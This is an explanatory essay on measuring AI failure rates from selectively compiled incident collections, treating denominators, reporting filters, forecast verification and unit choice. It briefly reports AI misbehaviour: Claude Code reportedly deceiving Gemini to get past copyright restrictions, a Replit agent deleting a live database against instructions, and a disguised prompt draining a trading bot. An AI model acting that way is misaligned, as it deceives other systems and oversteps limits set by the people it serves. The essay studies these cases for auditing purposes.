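# Auditing AI systems when failure reports are selectively compiled

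## Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

An audit of an AI system examines how often the system fails in use, how it fails, and whether the confidence it attaches to its answers can be trusted. Much of the public evidence on these questions is in collections, which are sets of reports that someone assembled because they describe failures. A collection can show an auditor what goes wrong, sometimes in great detail. But it leaves out the occasions when the same system worked, so the number of entries cannot show how often the system fails.

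### Three kinds of collection

Incident databases are the most formal compilations of failure reports. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), its editors' guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. In the database's Incident 1825, on 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial service in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall, injuring nobody. The city's notice gives the minute of the accident, the nearest bus stop and the number of passengers, but not the distance the bus had driven, which is needed to calculate accidents per kilometre.

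Galleries of mistakes are compiled more loosely. Users post a screenshot or a shared chat because the output is absurd or alarming, and other people gather the posts. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this systematically for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers intend. They searched X for posts with screenshots or chat links, collected more than 183,000 transcripts, and identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In one incident, according to Common Dreams, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code was helping a user transcribe a YouTube video and got past copyright restrictions by convincing Google's Gemini that the user had a hearing impairment.

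Jailbreak lists contain prompts that got past a model's safeguards when someone deliberately tried to make it fail. Incident databases also include a few deliberate attacks. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one, Incident 1556, in which an X user reportedly used a disguised prompt to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. An entry of either kind shows that one attempt worked but doesn't record the attempts that failed.

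Journalists, researchers and campaigners use collections of failure reports to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous or that safeguards are falling behind. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cited a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that the technology's potential for harm had become clearer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presented the rise in the AI Incident Database, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, alongside its finding that responsible-AI testing lags behind deployment. The 2026 World Disasters Report also drew on incident trends, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Developers also report selectively, usually in their own favour. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish capability test scores, while most cells in its table of safety and responsibility tests were empty.

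People who compile collections of failure reports tend to be more careful about what the counts show than people who quote them. Atherton warns readers of the AI Incident Database not to take clusters of entries as measures of how often harms occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures involving AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates incidence, prevalence or the risk of a particular vendor.

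### What a count is made of

Three quantities determine how many reports a collection will hold. Exposure, also called the denominator, is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, for a stated kind of failure, unit of use and population. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure which occurred ends up in the collection. Multiplied together, they give the number of reports to expect:

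**reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

"Reports" here means distinct failures, after the compilers have merged duplicates. Merging can greatly reduce the count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of October 2025, and 5,300 news reports about them.

Two invented systems show how badly a raw count can mislead.

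| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 uses | 100,000 uses |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting probability | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Reports | 100 | 20 |

System B fails ten times as often as System A but has only 20 reports to A's 100. Both systems produced the same number of failures, because B had a tenth of A's exposure. The entire difference in reports comes from A's failures being reported more often. A could be a consumer chatbot whose users like to post its mistakes, and B an internal company tool whose staff keep quiet about its failures.

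Suppose an auditor then learns the exposure of both systems and divides each report count by it, getting one report per 10,000 uses for A and one per 5,000 for B. The ranking is now right, but B looks only twice as bad as A, and both figures are too low, A's by a factor of 10 and B's by a factor of 50. Dividing reports by exposure gives the failure rate multiplied by the reporting probability, and an auditor can't separate the two using the collection alone. A hundred reports from a million uses are equally consistent with a system that fails once in 1,000 uses and has one failure in ten reported, and with a system that fails once in ten uses and has one failure in a thousand reported.

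Rankings of companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the risks that companies disclose to US regulators, and found that OpenAI, which was not among the listed companies in the sample, was linked to more incidents than any of them except Alphabet. That may reflect worse products, but it may also reflect very heavy use and press coverage. The paper notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors.

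Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing exposure figure the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, asks what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year, and offers four readings:

- systems fail more often;
- people report more of the failures they notice;
- people have become better at detecting failures;
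- deployment has doubled.

In the first reading, the failure rate changes, and in the last, exposure changes. Better reporting and better detection both raise the reporting probability, since someone has to notice a failure before anyone can report it. Any one of these changes would raise System A's count from 100 to 200: a failure rate of 1 in 500, a reporting probability of 1 in 5, or 2,000,000 uses. The count would also double if use tripled while the failure rate fell by a third, even though the system would have become safer.

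The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London that works from public posts on X, recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The observatory acknowledged that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Those are exposure and reporting probability, two of the three factors in the product, so the near-doubling alone does not establish that AI systems became more likely to escape control between June and July. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), in The News International, reports that the observatory called on companies to monitor and disclose serious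 incidents and on governments to introduce emergency powers that could temporarily restrict AI services. The individual cases may be serious enough to justify action without any rate. News of the surge later became an entry in another collection, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to address part of this problem in their earlier study. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study's six months, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject does not easily explain the whole increase. If the 1.7-fold rise captured every change in people's readiness to post, a factor of about 2.9 would remain, which would still combine heavier use and more frequent failure in unknown proportions.

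A failure rate also needs the right denominator. Dividing those 698 incidents by the 183,420 transcripts gives 0.38%, but this is the yield of the researchers' search, not the rate of failure in ordinary use, because they found the transcripts by searching for words associated with scheming. News coverage is a poor denominator for a similar reason. Stanford HAI reads the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers its entries automatically from news sources, as showing a sharp increase, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The OECD says on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, but neither gives a failure rate, because neither accounts for how often AI systems are used.

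Santoro cites self-driving vehicles as an exception. Regulators know the number of crashes and can also know the miles driven, so they can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies and years. For other AI systems, the total amount of use is usually unknown. Nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, for instance, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose them and vendors do not publish how many there are.

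### What weather forecasters do differently

Weather services avoid the problem of a missing denominator by issuing forecasts on a schedule, before anyone knows the outcome. They can later compare each forecast with what happened, a practice meteorologists call verification. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group on the subject, compares a forecast to an experiment, which nobody would consider complete before learning its result. Checking every scheduled forecast includes the uneventful days as well as the memorable misses, so neither forecasters nor critics can count only the cases that suit them.

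An early example also shows where a complete record can go wrong. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental programme of tornado forecasts, whose history Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells. From March to May, twice a day, Finley declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy treats these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado", as Finley did, and pools them into one table:

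| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of the 2,803 forecasts, 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 were correct, or 96.6%. Finley published percentages of this kind without further comment. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without knowing anything about the weather.

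Finley had the full denominator, but his measure of accuracy gave the same credit for each of 2,680 easy calls as for each of 28 difficult ones. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, shows that despite the 96.6% accuracy, 72% of the tornado forecasts were false alarms and Finley caught only slightly more than half of the tornadoes. Accuracy misleads auditors in the same way when a system rarely fails. A monitor that never raised an alarm about System A would be right 99.9% of the time.

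Gilbert proposed a score that leaves out the easy calls, when Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred. Of the 123 remaining occasions, Finley correctly forecast a tornado on 28. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have been hits by luck. Subtracting these from both numbers leaves 26.2 out of 121.2, or 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm, 72 of 2,752, to get 0.523. Under either score, a forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets zero. The two scores differ because they measure different things, so more data would not make them agree.

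Even with a complete table, the failure rate depends on the choice of denominator. A critic of Finley might have collected only his 23 missed tornadoes. Dividing them by the 51 tornadoes that occurred gives a miss rate of 45%, while dividing them by the 2,703 occasions when he forecast no tornado gives an error rate of 0.9%. Both rates are correct, and a reader who sees only "23 failures" cannot tell which is meant.

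The observations had gaps too. Finley conceded that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts and that the reports were incomplete when he wrote. Because some tornadoes may have gone unrecorded, some of his false alarms may have been correct predictions and some of his correct negatives may have been misses. Glahn (2005) explains in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future* that modern tornado warnings produce only a partial table, because someone must first define which of the countless moments without a warning count as a "no". Finley's schedule defined these cases in advance. Most AI systems are closer to the modern warnings, since nobody has defined what counts as an occasion when the system could have failed but did not.

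An auditor can seldom check every use of an AI system the way Finley checked every forecast. The auditor can instead draw a representative sample, selecting cases with known probabilities from the target population, which is the full set of uses the audit is meant to cover. Because the probabilities are known, the auditor can use the sample to make estimates about that population. A collection of failure reports does not allow this, because nobody knows how likely each use was to be included.

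When a system attaches probabilities to its answers, auditors also need to judge its stated confidence, as forecasters have long done. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Meteorologists call this property reliability, and measures such as the Brier score reflect it. Calculating these measures requires the successes as well as the failures. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and 800 are right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, but its accuracy would appear to be 0% in a critic's collection of only the 200 wrong answers and 100% in a developer's collection of only the 800 right ones.

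## How failures get into a collection and what the collection can show

The chance that a failure is reported in a collection depends on who compiles the collection and by what rules. Volunteers and editors add entries to the AI Incident Database by hand. Software gathers entries for the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from the news, and a small team of researchers searched for the entries in the Agent Incident Registry.

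### Who gathers the entries

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, which invites people to submit an event even if they doubt it qualifies. In practice, a small group submits most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors happen to come across an article about a failure and send it in, though some use keyword alerts or translation software to find more.

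Human editors then sort the reports into incidents. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, editors usually add a later article about the same event to the existing incident as another report. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. In September the newest entry on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697, but incident numbers are identifiers and don't give the total. The database's scope is wide and includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Recent entries describe an AI note-taker that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record, and a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing.

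The OECD monitor draws on news articles rather than submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident), or unrelated. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as the AI Incident Database, and 5,312 hazards.

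*The Agent Incident Registry* covers AI agents, systems that act through software tools with some authority of their own. Its compilers at the software company Anaconda searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and froze the catalogue in September 2026 at 487 records. They admitted a record only if it had a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. They left out deepfakes, audits of biased output and most jailbreaks that only produce text.

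More than half of the registry's records (285 of 487) are researchers' demonstrations or flaws disclosed to vendors, and only five of those 285 involved real harm. The compilers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

### Six filters between a failure and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass in sequence before it appears in a public database. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

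| Filter | What has to happen | How a failure drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that someone can notice | A patient never reads the false line in the medical record |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | A rejected borrower does not know that a model scored the application |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The operator kept no logs, or deleted them |
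| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Staff know, but a confidentiality agreement keeps them quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers the case in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The case is a deepfake scam, which the Agent Incident Registry excludes |

A filter's pass rate is the share of failures reaching it that get through. The reporting probability is the product of the six pass rates. If every filter passes 70%, the reporting probability is 0.7⁶ = 0.118, or about 12%, so about 88% of failures go unreported even though each filter stops only 30% of those that reach it.

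Multiplication also magnifies differences between kinds of failure. A kind of failure that passes each filter 90% of the time enters the collection in 53% of cases, while one that passes each filter 30% of the time enters in 0.07% of cases. If both were equally common, the collection would hold 729 entries about the first for every entry about the second. A change at a single filter also changes the count. Suppose people learn to recognise cloned voices, and attribution improves from 70% to 90% while the other five filters stay at 70%. The number of entries would rise by 29% with no change in the number of failures.

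The failures that get into a collection most easily are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, and they happen to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company has to comment. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a moderate chance of being included. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to pursue a complaint, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

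Some evidence suggests that few reports come from the companies themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents in their own US securities filings. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect statements from developers and deployers since 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) checked the 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as such responses. Only five were official statements that the company had volunteered. Most of the rest recorded what victims, legislators or other outsiders did, or what a spokesperson said when a journalist asked.

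Disclosure depends heavily on the press, and Richards and colleagues note that published incidents tend to be surprising or controversial. If a type of failure became routine and lost its news value, fewer cases would enter the databases, even though it could still be happening just as often.

### Counts follow the people who report

When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent one. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing of interest or when they ran out of time, so the number of reports may be a poor measure of public attention.

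Which incidents are collected can depend on a few people. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this cluster may reflect the interests of a small team of editors, who submitted many of the reports.

The largest block of records in the Agent Incident Registry comes from one independent research site, embracethered.com. The compilers' main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm. The site contributed 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share with real harm to 31% (81 of 261), and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. How harmful agent failures look in this registry therefore depends a good deal on how often a few security researchers publish.

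Large companies also dominate the collections. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of incidents in the AI Incident Database had one of 16 big technology firms as developer or deployer. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to securities filings, which leaves out private companies. As with OpenAI's high count, heavy use and press coverage may explain much of this concentration. Nearly all the press reports in the AI Incident Database are in English.

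A second collection does not always provide an independent check either. The Agent Incident Registry draws on English-language searches and, for some events elsewhere, on summaries from the AI Incident Database. A failure missing from one collection is therefore likely to be missing from the other.

Selection can even create a misleading pattern inside a collection. Among the 336 registry records, the share with real harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that must ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the groups contain different types of record. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 are researchers' demonstrations or disclosed flaws, which almost never involve harm, while 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents are events from real use. Most of the apparent effect of autonomy disappeared when the compilers gave every group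 in the full catalogue the same mix of these types. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, though these figures are rough because some groups contain only one or two records of a given type.

### Errors in the count itself

A collection may list the same failure more than once. The OECD monitor compares articles within a moving window of four days, so it may list an event again if a newspaper returns to the story after a week or a lawsuit revives it after a year. During manual merging, 19% of the Agent Incident Registry's candidates turned out to be duplicates, which gives an idea of the scale of the problem.

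The opposite error occurs when one entry represents many cases. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database lists the scandal as one incident, though editors could have justified a separate entry for each family. Similarly, the Agent Incident Registry has a single record for a research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 genuine downloads. Paeth and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow with chatbots, because even a rare error can affect thousands of people when millions use the same system.

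Some entries are composites, based on an article about a pattern rather than a single event. A journalist who writes that chatbots often give bad medical advice may mention several cases without enough detail to separate them. The OECD monitor picks up many such stories. The AI Incident Database tries to filter them out but sometimes accepts a cluster of events under one title.

Dates in a collection can also be uncertain or late. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the Dutch scandal began, because it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use. Where a start date is known, the entry often carries a later one. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the two dates wherever both were available and found a median delay of 117 days; a quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant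 whose arrest had been in the local news in October 2022. Counting entries by the date they were added would place that case almost four years too late.

Finally, AI may not have caused the harm. The AI Incident Database requires only an alleged harm and an implicated AI system. To establish causation, editors would have to know that the harm would not have happened without the system, which Paeth and colleagues consider often impossible to know. In Incident 1691, a man who stabbed three children in Zürich in 2024 had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. A news report cannot show whether he would have done it anyway. The Agent Incident Registry labels two of its records as not involving AI and flags another 113 because it is debatable whether the agent acted or, for example, a person acted on its output.

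### One question put to two databases

Mengesha and colleagues used each of the two large databases to try to determine how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, when a user in the United States sought support. They compared 2024 with 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
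| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated number of harms in the entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Of the 12 matches for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six described individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers deliberately got a chatbot to give harmful answers. The last three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's statement and the persona review produced almost all of the estimate in the third row. The count rose by several orders of magnitude when OpenAI published its figure.

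The OECD monitor returned more than six times as many matches for 2025, 77 in all, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed composites and duplicates. They counted four harms in those cases.

The problem grew sixfold, almost tenfold or at least five-thousandfold in a year, depending on which row is quoted. The individual cases tripled in both databases, from two to six and from one to three. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the numbers are tiny and the two databases draw on much of the same news. All of these figures are also very small compared with the number of such conversations, most of which leave no trace outside the chat. That number is in the millions a year, according to an estimate from usage data.

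### What an auditor can take from a collection

A single well-documented entry is enough to show that a failure is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, after being told repeatedly not to touch anything. If a vendor says its agent cannot do this, one confirmed case refutes the claim, however many tasks went well.

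Such an entry can also show how the failure happened. The Replit agent could issue several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one. This suggests a specific safeguard, requiring approval for each such command, which an auditor can look for in other products without knowing how often the failure occurs.

The entries also set a lower bound on the number of failures, which is the number of confirmed cases left once an auditor has removed duplicates, composites and doubtful attributions. Mengesha and colleagues think that even an uncleaned database usually gives a reasonable minimum, because so many harms go unreported. That may hold for broad categories, but the self-harm figures suggest that narrow questions need a cleaned one. An empty search result is much weaker evidence of how many failures occurred. If each failure has a 12% chance of producing an entry, independently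 of the others, ten failures will produce no entries more than a quarter of the time.

A collection cannot establish how common failures are, or whether their frequency is changing, without figures for exposure and for the probability that a failure is reported. The method of compiling can also change. The OECD describes a separate procedure for entries in its incident monitor from before November 2024, which makes it risky to compare 2024 with 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and describes the patterns as changes in media coverage.

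Ranking vendors is even worse, because it can reward secrecy. The Agent Incident Registry notes that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in the catalogue. A company that publishes its flaws would therefore rank below one that hides them.

Selectively compiled collections are still useful for purposes that don't require a failure rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists two of these among the uses of incident reports: preventing repeat failures and discovering new risks. The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model. According to the database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Calculating that decline requires a count of passenger miles, but investigators who find a faulty part after a crash can have it replaced across the fleet without first estimating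 how often it breaks. NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, states that the system's reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of events.

The comparison with aviation makes AI databases look somewhat better than they are. Specialist investigators write aviation's accident files, whereas most AI entries are based on news articles. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that these articles seldom contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. They cite one case that shows how better files could help. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, public investigators released detailed reports, and a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from this one accident.

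Thinner records can still improve an audit by showing what its tests leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its catalogue with InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker who plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as an agent deleting files or publishing something nobody had asked it to publish, and 87 of those failures did real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test without facing the conditions that led to any of these 92 failures.

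## Choosing the failure, the unit of use and the population

### Four parts of an audit question

Suppose customers complain that a shop's chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds. Before anyone can measure how often this happens, someone has to decide what counts as a wrong answer, which conversations or customers to include, and over what period. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a form for these decisions. It is called SORT after its four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. Together they make one question:

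**Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [time]?**

The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the failure. This approach draws on PICO, a scheme doctors use to frame clinical questions by patient, intervention, comparison and outcome.

The complaint about refunds can lead to at least two valid questions:

- Among conversations in which a customer asks the chatbot about a refund, in how many does it misstate the shop's rules, per month?
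- Among customers who ask the chatbot about a refund, how many give up money the shop owes them because of its answer, per month?

Say 4,000 customers hold 10,000 such conversations in a month. The chatbot misstates the rules in 200 conversations, and 20 customers give up a refund as a result. The failure rate is then 2% of conversations or 0.5% of customers. An engineer trying to fix the chatbot needs the 2%, while a consumer regulator will probably care more about the 0.5%. If the shop emailed every customer a correct summary of the rules, the 0.5% might fall to almost nothing while the 2% stayed the same.

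A question can also be too narrow to answer. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. A search of an incident database would return few full matches but many partial ones, such as cases involving adults, or teenagers who survived an attempt. They suggest treating a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need widening.

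SORT calls for a count of failures, which can rise while the failure rate falls. For their own question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage data that US users sought support in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of failures rose by two-thirds, but the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot.

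### The unit of use

The failure rate depends on the denominator, as it did with Finley's missed tornadoes. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in medicine. In the hypothetical hospital below, each of 1,000 patient encounters involves 200 model outputs and five AI-assisted decisions, and ten patients come to harm.

| Unit | What it includes | Exposure | Harms per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
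| Model output | Every prediction, score or flag, even if no clinician sees it | 200,000 | 0.005% |
| AI-assisted decision | Every recommendation to which a clinician responds | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Patient encounter | Every encounter in which an AI system is active | 1,000 | 1% |

A hospital could advertise the 0.005% and a critic could quote the 1%, and both figures would be arithmetically correct. The units also differ in how easily a hospital can use them. Current record systems can't trace which of hundreds of outputs contributed to a patient's outcome. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their records flagged them, but most records don't. Encounters are the easiest to approximate from existing data, but counting them gives equal weight to cases where AI played a trivial part and cases where it drove the diagnosis. None of the three rates shows that AI caused the harm, because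 that would require a comparison with unassisted care.

Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a single rate can hide large differences between groups. If 80% of the hypothetical hospital's encounters involved insured patients and 20% involved uninsured patients, its overall rate of 1% could reflect rates of 0.5% for insured patients and 3% for uninsured patients.

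For chatbots, the unit of use is usually the query or message, the conversation, or the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for the same phenomena by message and by user. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of those users. These percentages describe users' distress rather than the model's failures, but a failure rate would differ between units in the same way. Counting messages is suited to comparing two model versions, counting conversations to studying harms that build up over many exchanges, and counting users to measuring how many people a problem reaches.

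OpenAI's figures on suicide need more care because they differ in definition as well as unit, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its figure for messages, 0.05%, also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The natural unit for agents is often the task, since a person who delegates a job wants to know whether the whole job will be done correctly. An auditor should count the tasks the agent attempted as well as those it completed. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, finishes 70 and gets seven of those wrong, it fails on 10% of completed tasks but 37% of attempted ones.

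### From one step to a whole task

If an agent has a probability *p* of making a fatal mistake at each step, it gets through one step with probability 1 − *p*. It gets through *k* independent steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one failure is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a 50-step task, its chance of completing all 50 without failing is 0.99^50, or 0.605, so it fails on about 39% of tasks. The same calculation applies to a user who asks a chatbot 50 questions. To fail on only 1% of 50-step tasks, the agent would need a failure rate of about 0.02% per step, or one step in 5,000.

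Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used this reasoning to explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. If each extra minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure, the success rate falls exponentially with task length and each agent has a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 20 minutes.

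The formula assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at the next. Without that assumption, if 1% of steps fail, anywhere from 1% to 50% of 50-step tasks could contain a failure. The share is 1% if every step fails in the tasks that have failures, and 50% if no task has more than one.

Evidence from language models suggests that failures cluster. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Each model answered every version four times, giving 16 answers per family. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right in about 61% of families. The five models did so in 85.8% of families on average. A user whose work involves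 a type of question the model handles badly may therefore see repeated failures, while most users see none.

Agents show a similar pattern when they repeat a task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has run the same agents on the same tasks several times. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some tasks are too hard for a given agent, so repeating them mostly produces the same failure.

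The formula overstates the share of tasks or users affected when failures cluster, but it can understate that share because a step may become harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave two open models the same work at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared, largely because the longer task had longer lists in its prompt. A failure rate measured on the short tasks would therefore have been too low for the long ones.

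Ord has since abandoned the idea of a constant risk, concluding in 2026 that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that a curve of success against task length can't establish a declining risk either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, would produce the same curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. An auditor who needs a failure rate per task should therefore measure whole tasks where possible and use the formula only as a rough check.

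### Google's AI Overviews

In 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of its search results. Within weeks, users had collected screenshots of bad ones, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza and an answer to how many rocks to eat. A collection like this doesn't show how often failures occur, and not every example in this one was reliable. Google replied that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant, and that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread.

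Google also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. A violation means content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so an ordinary factual error wouldn't count. Google gave the figure while describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports. If it found the violations that way, the count leaves out any that nobody noticed or reported.

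In 2026 The New York Times published a much less favorable figure. It had asked the AI start-up Oumi to test Google's AI overviews with searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions compiled by OpenAI. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the report, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

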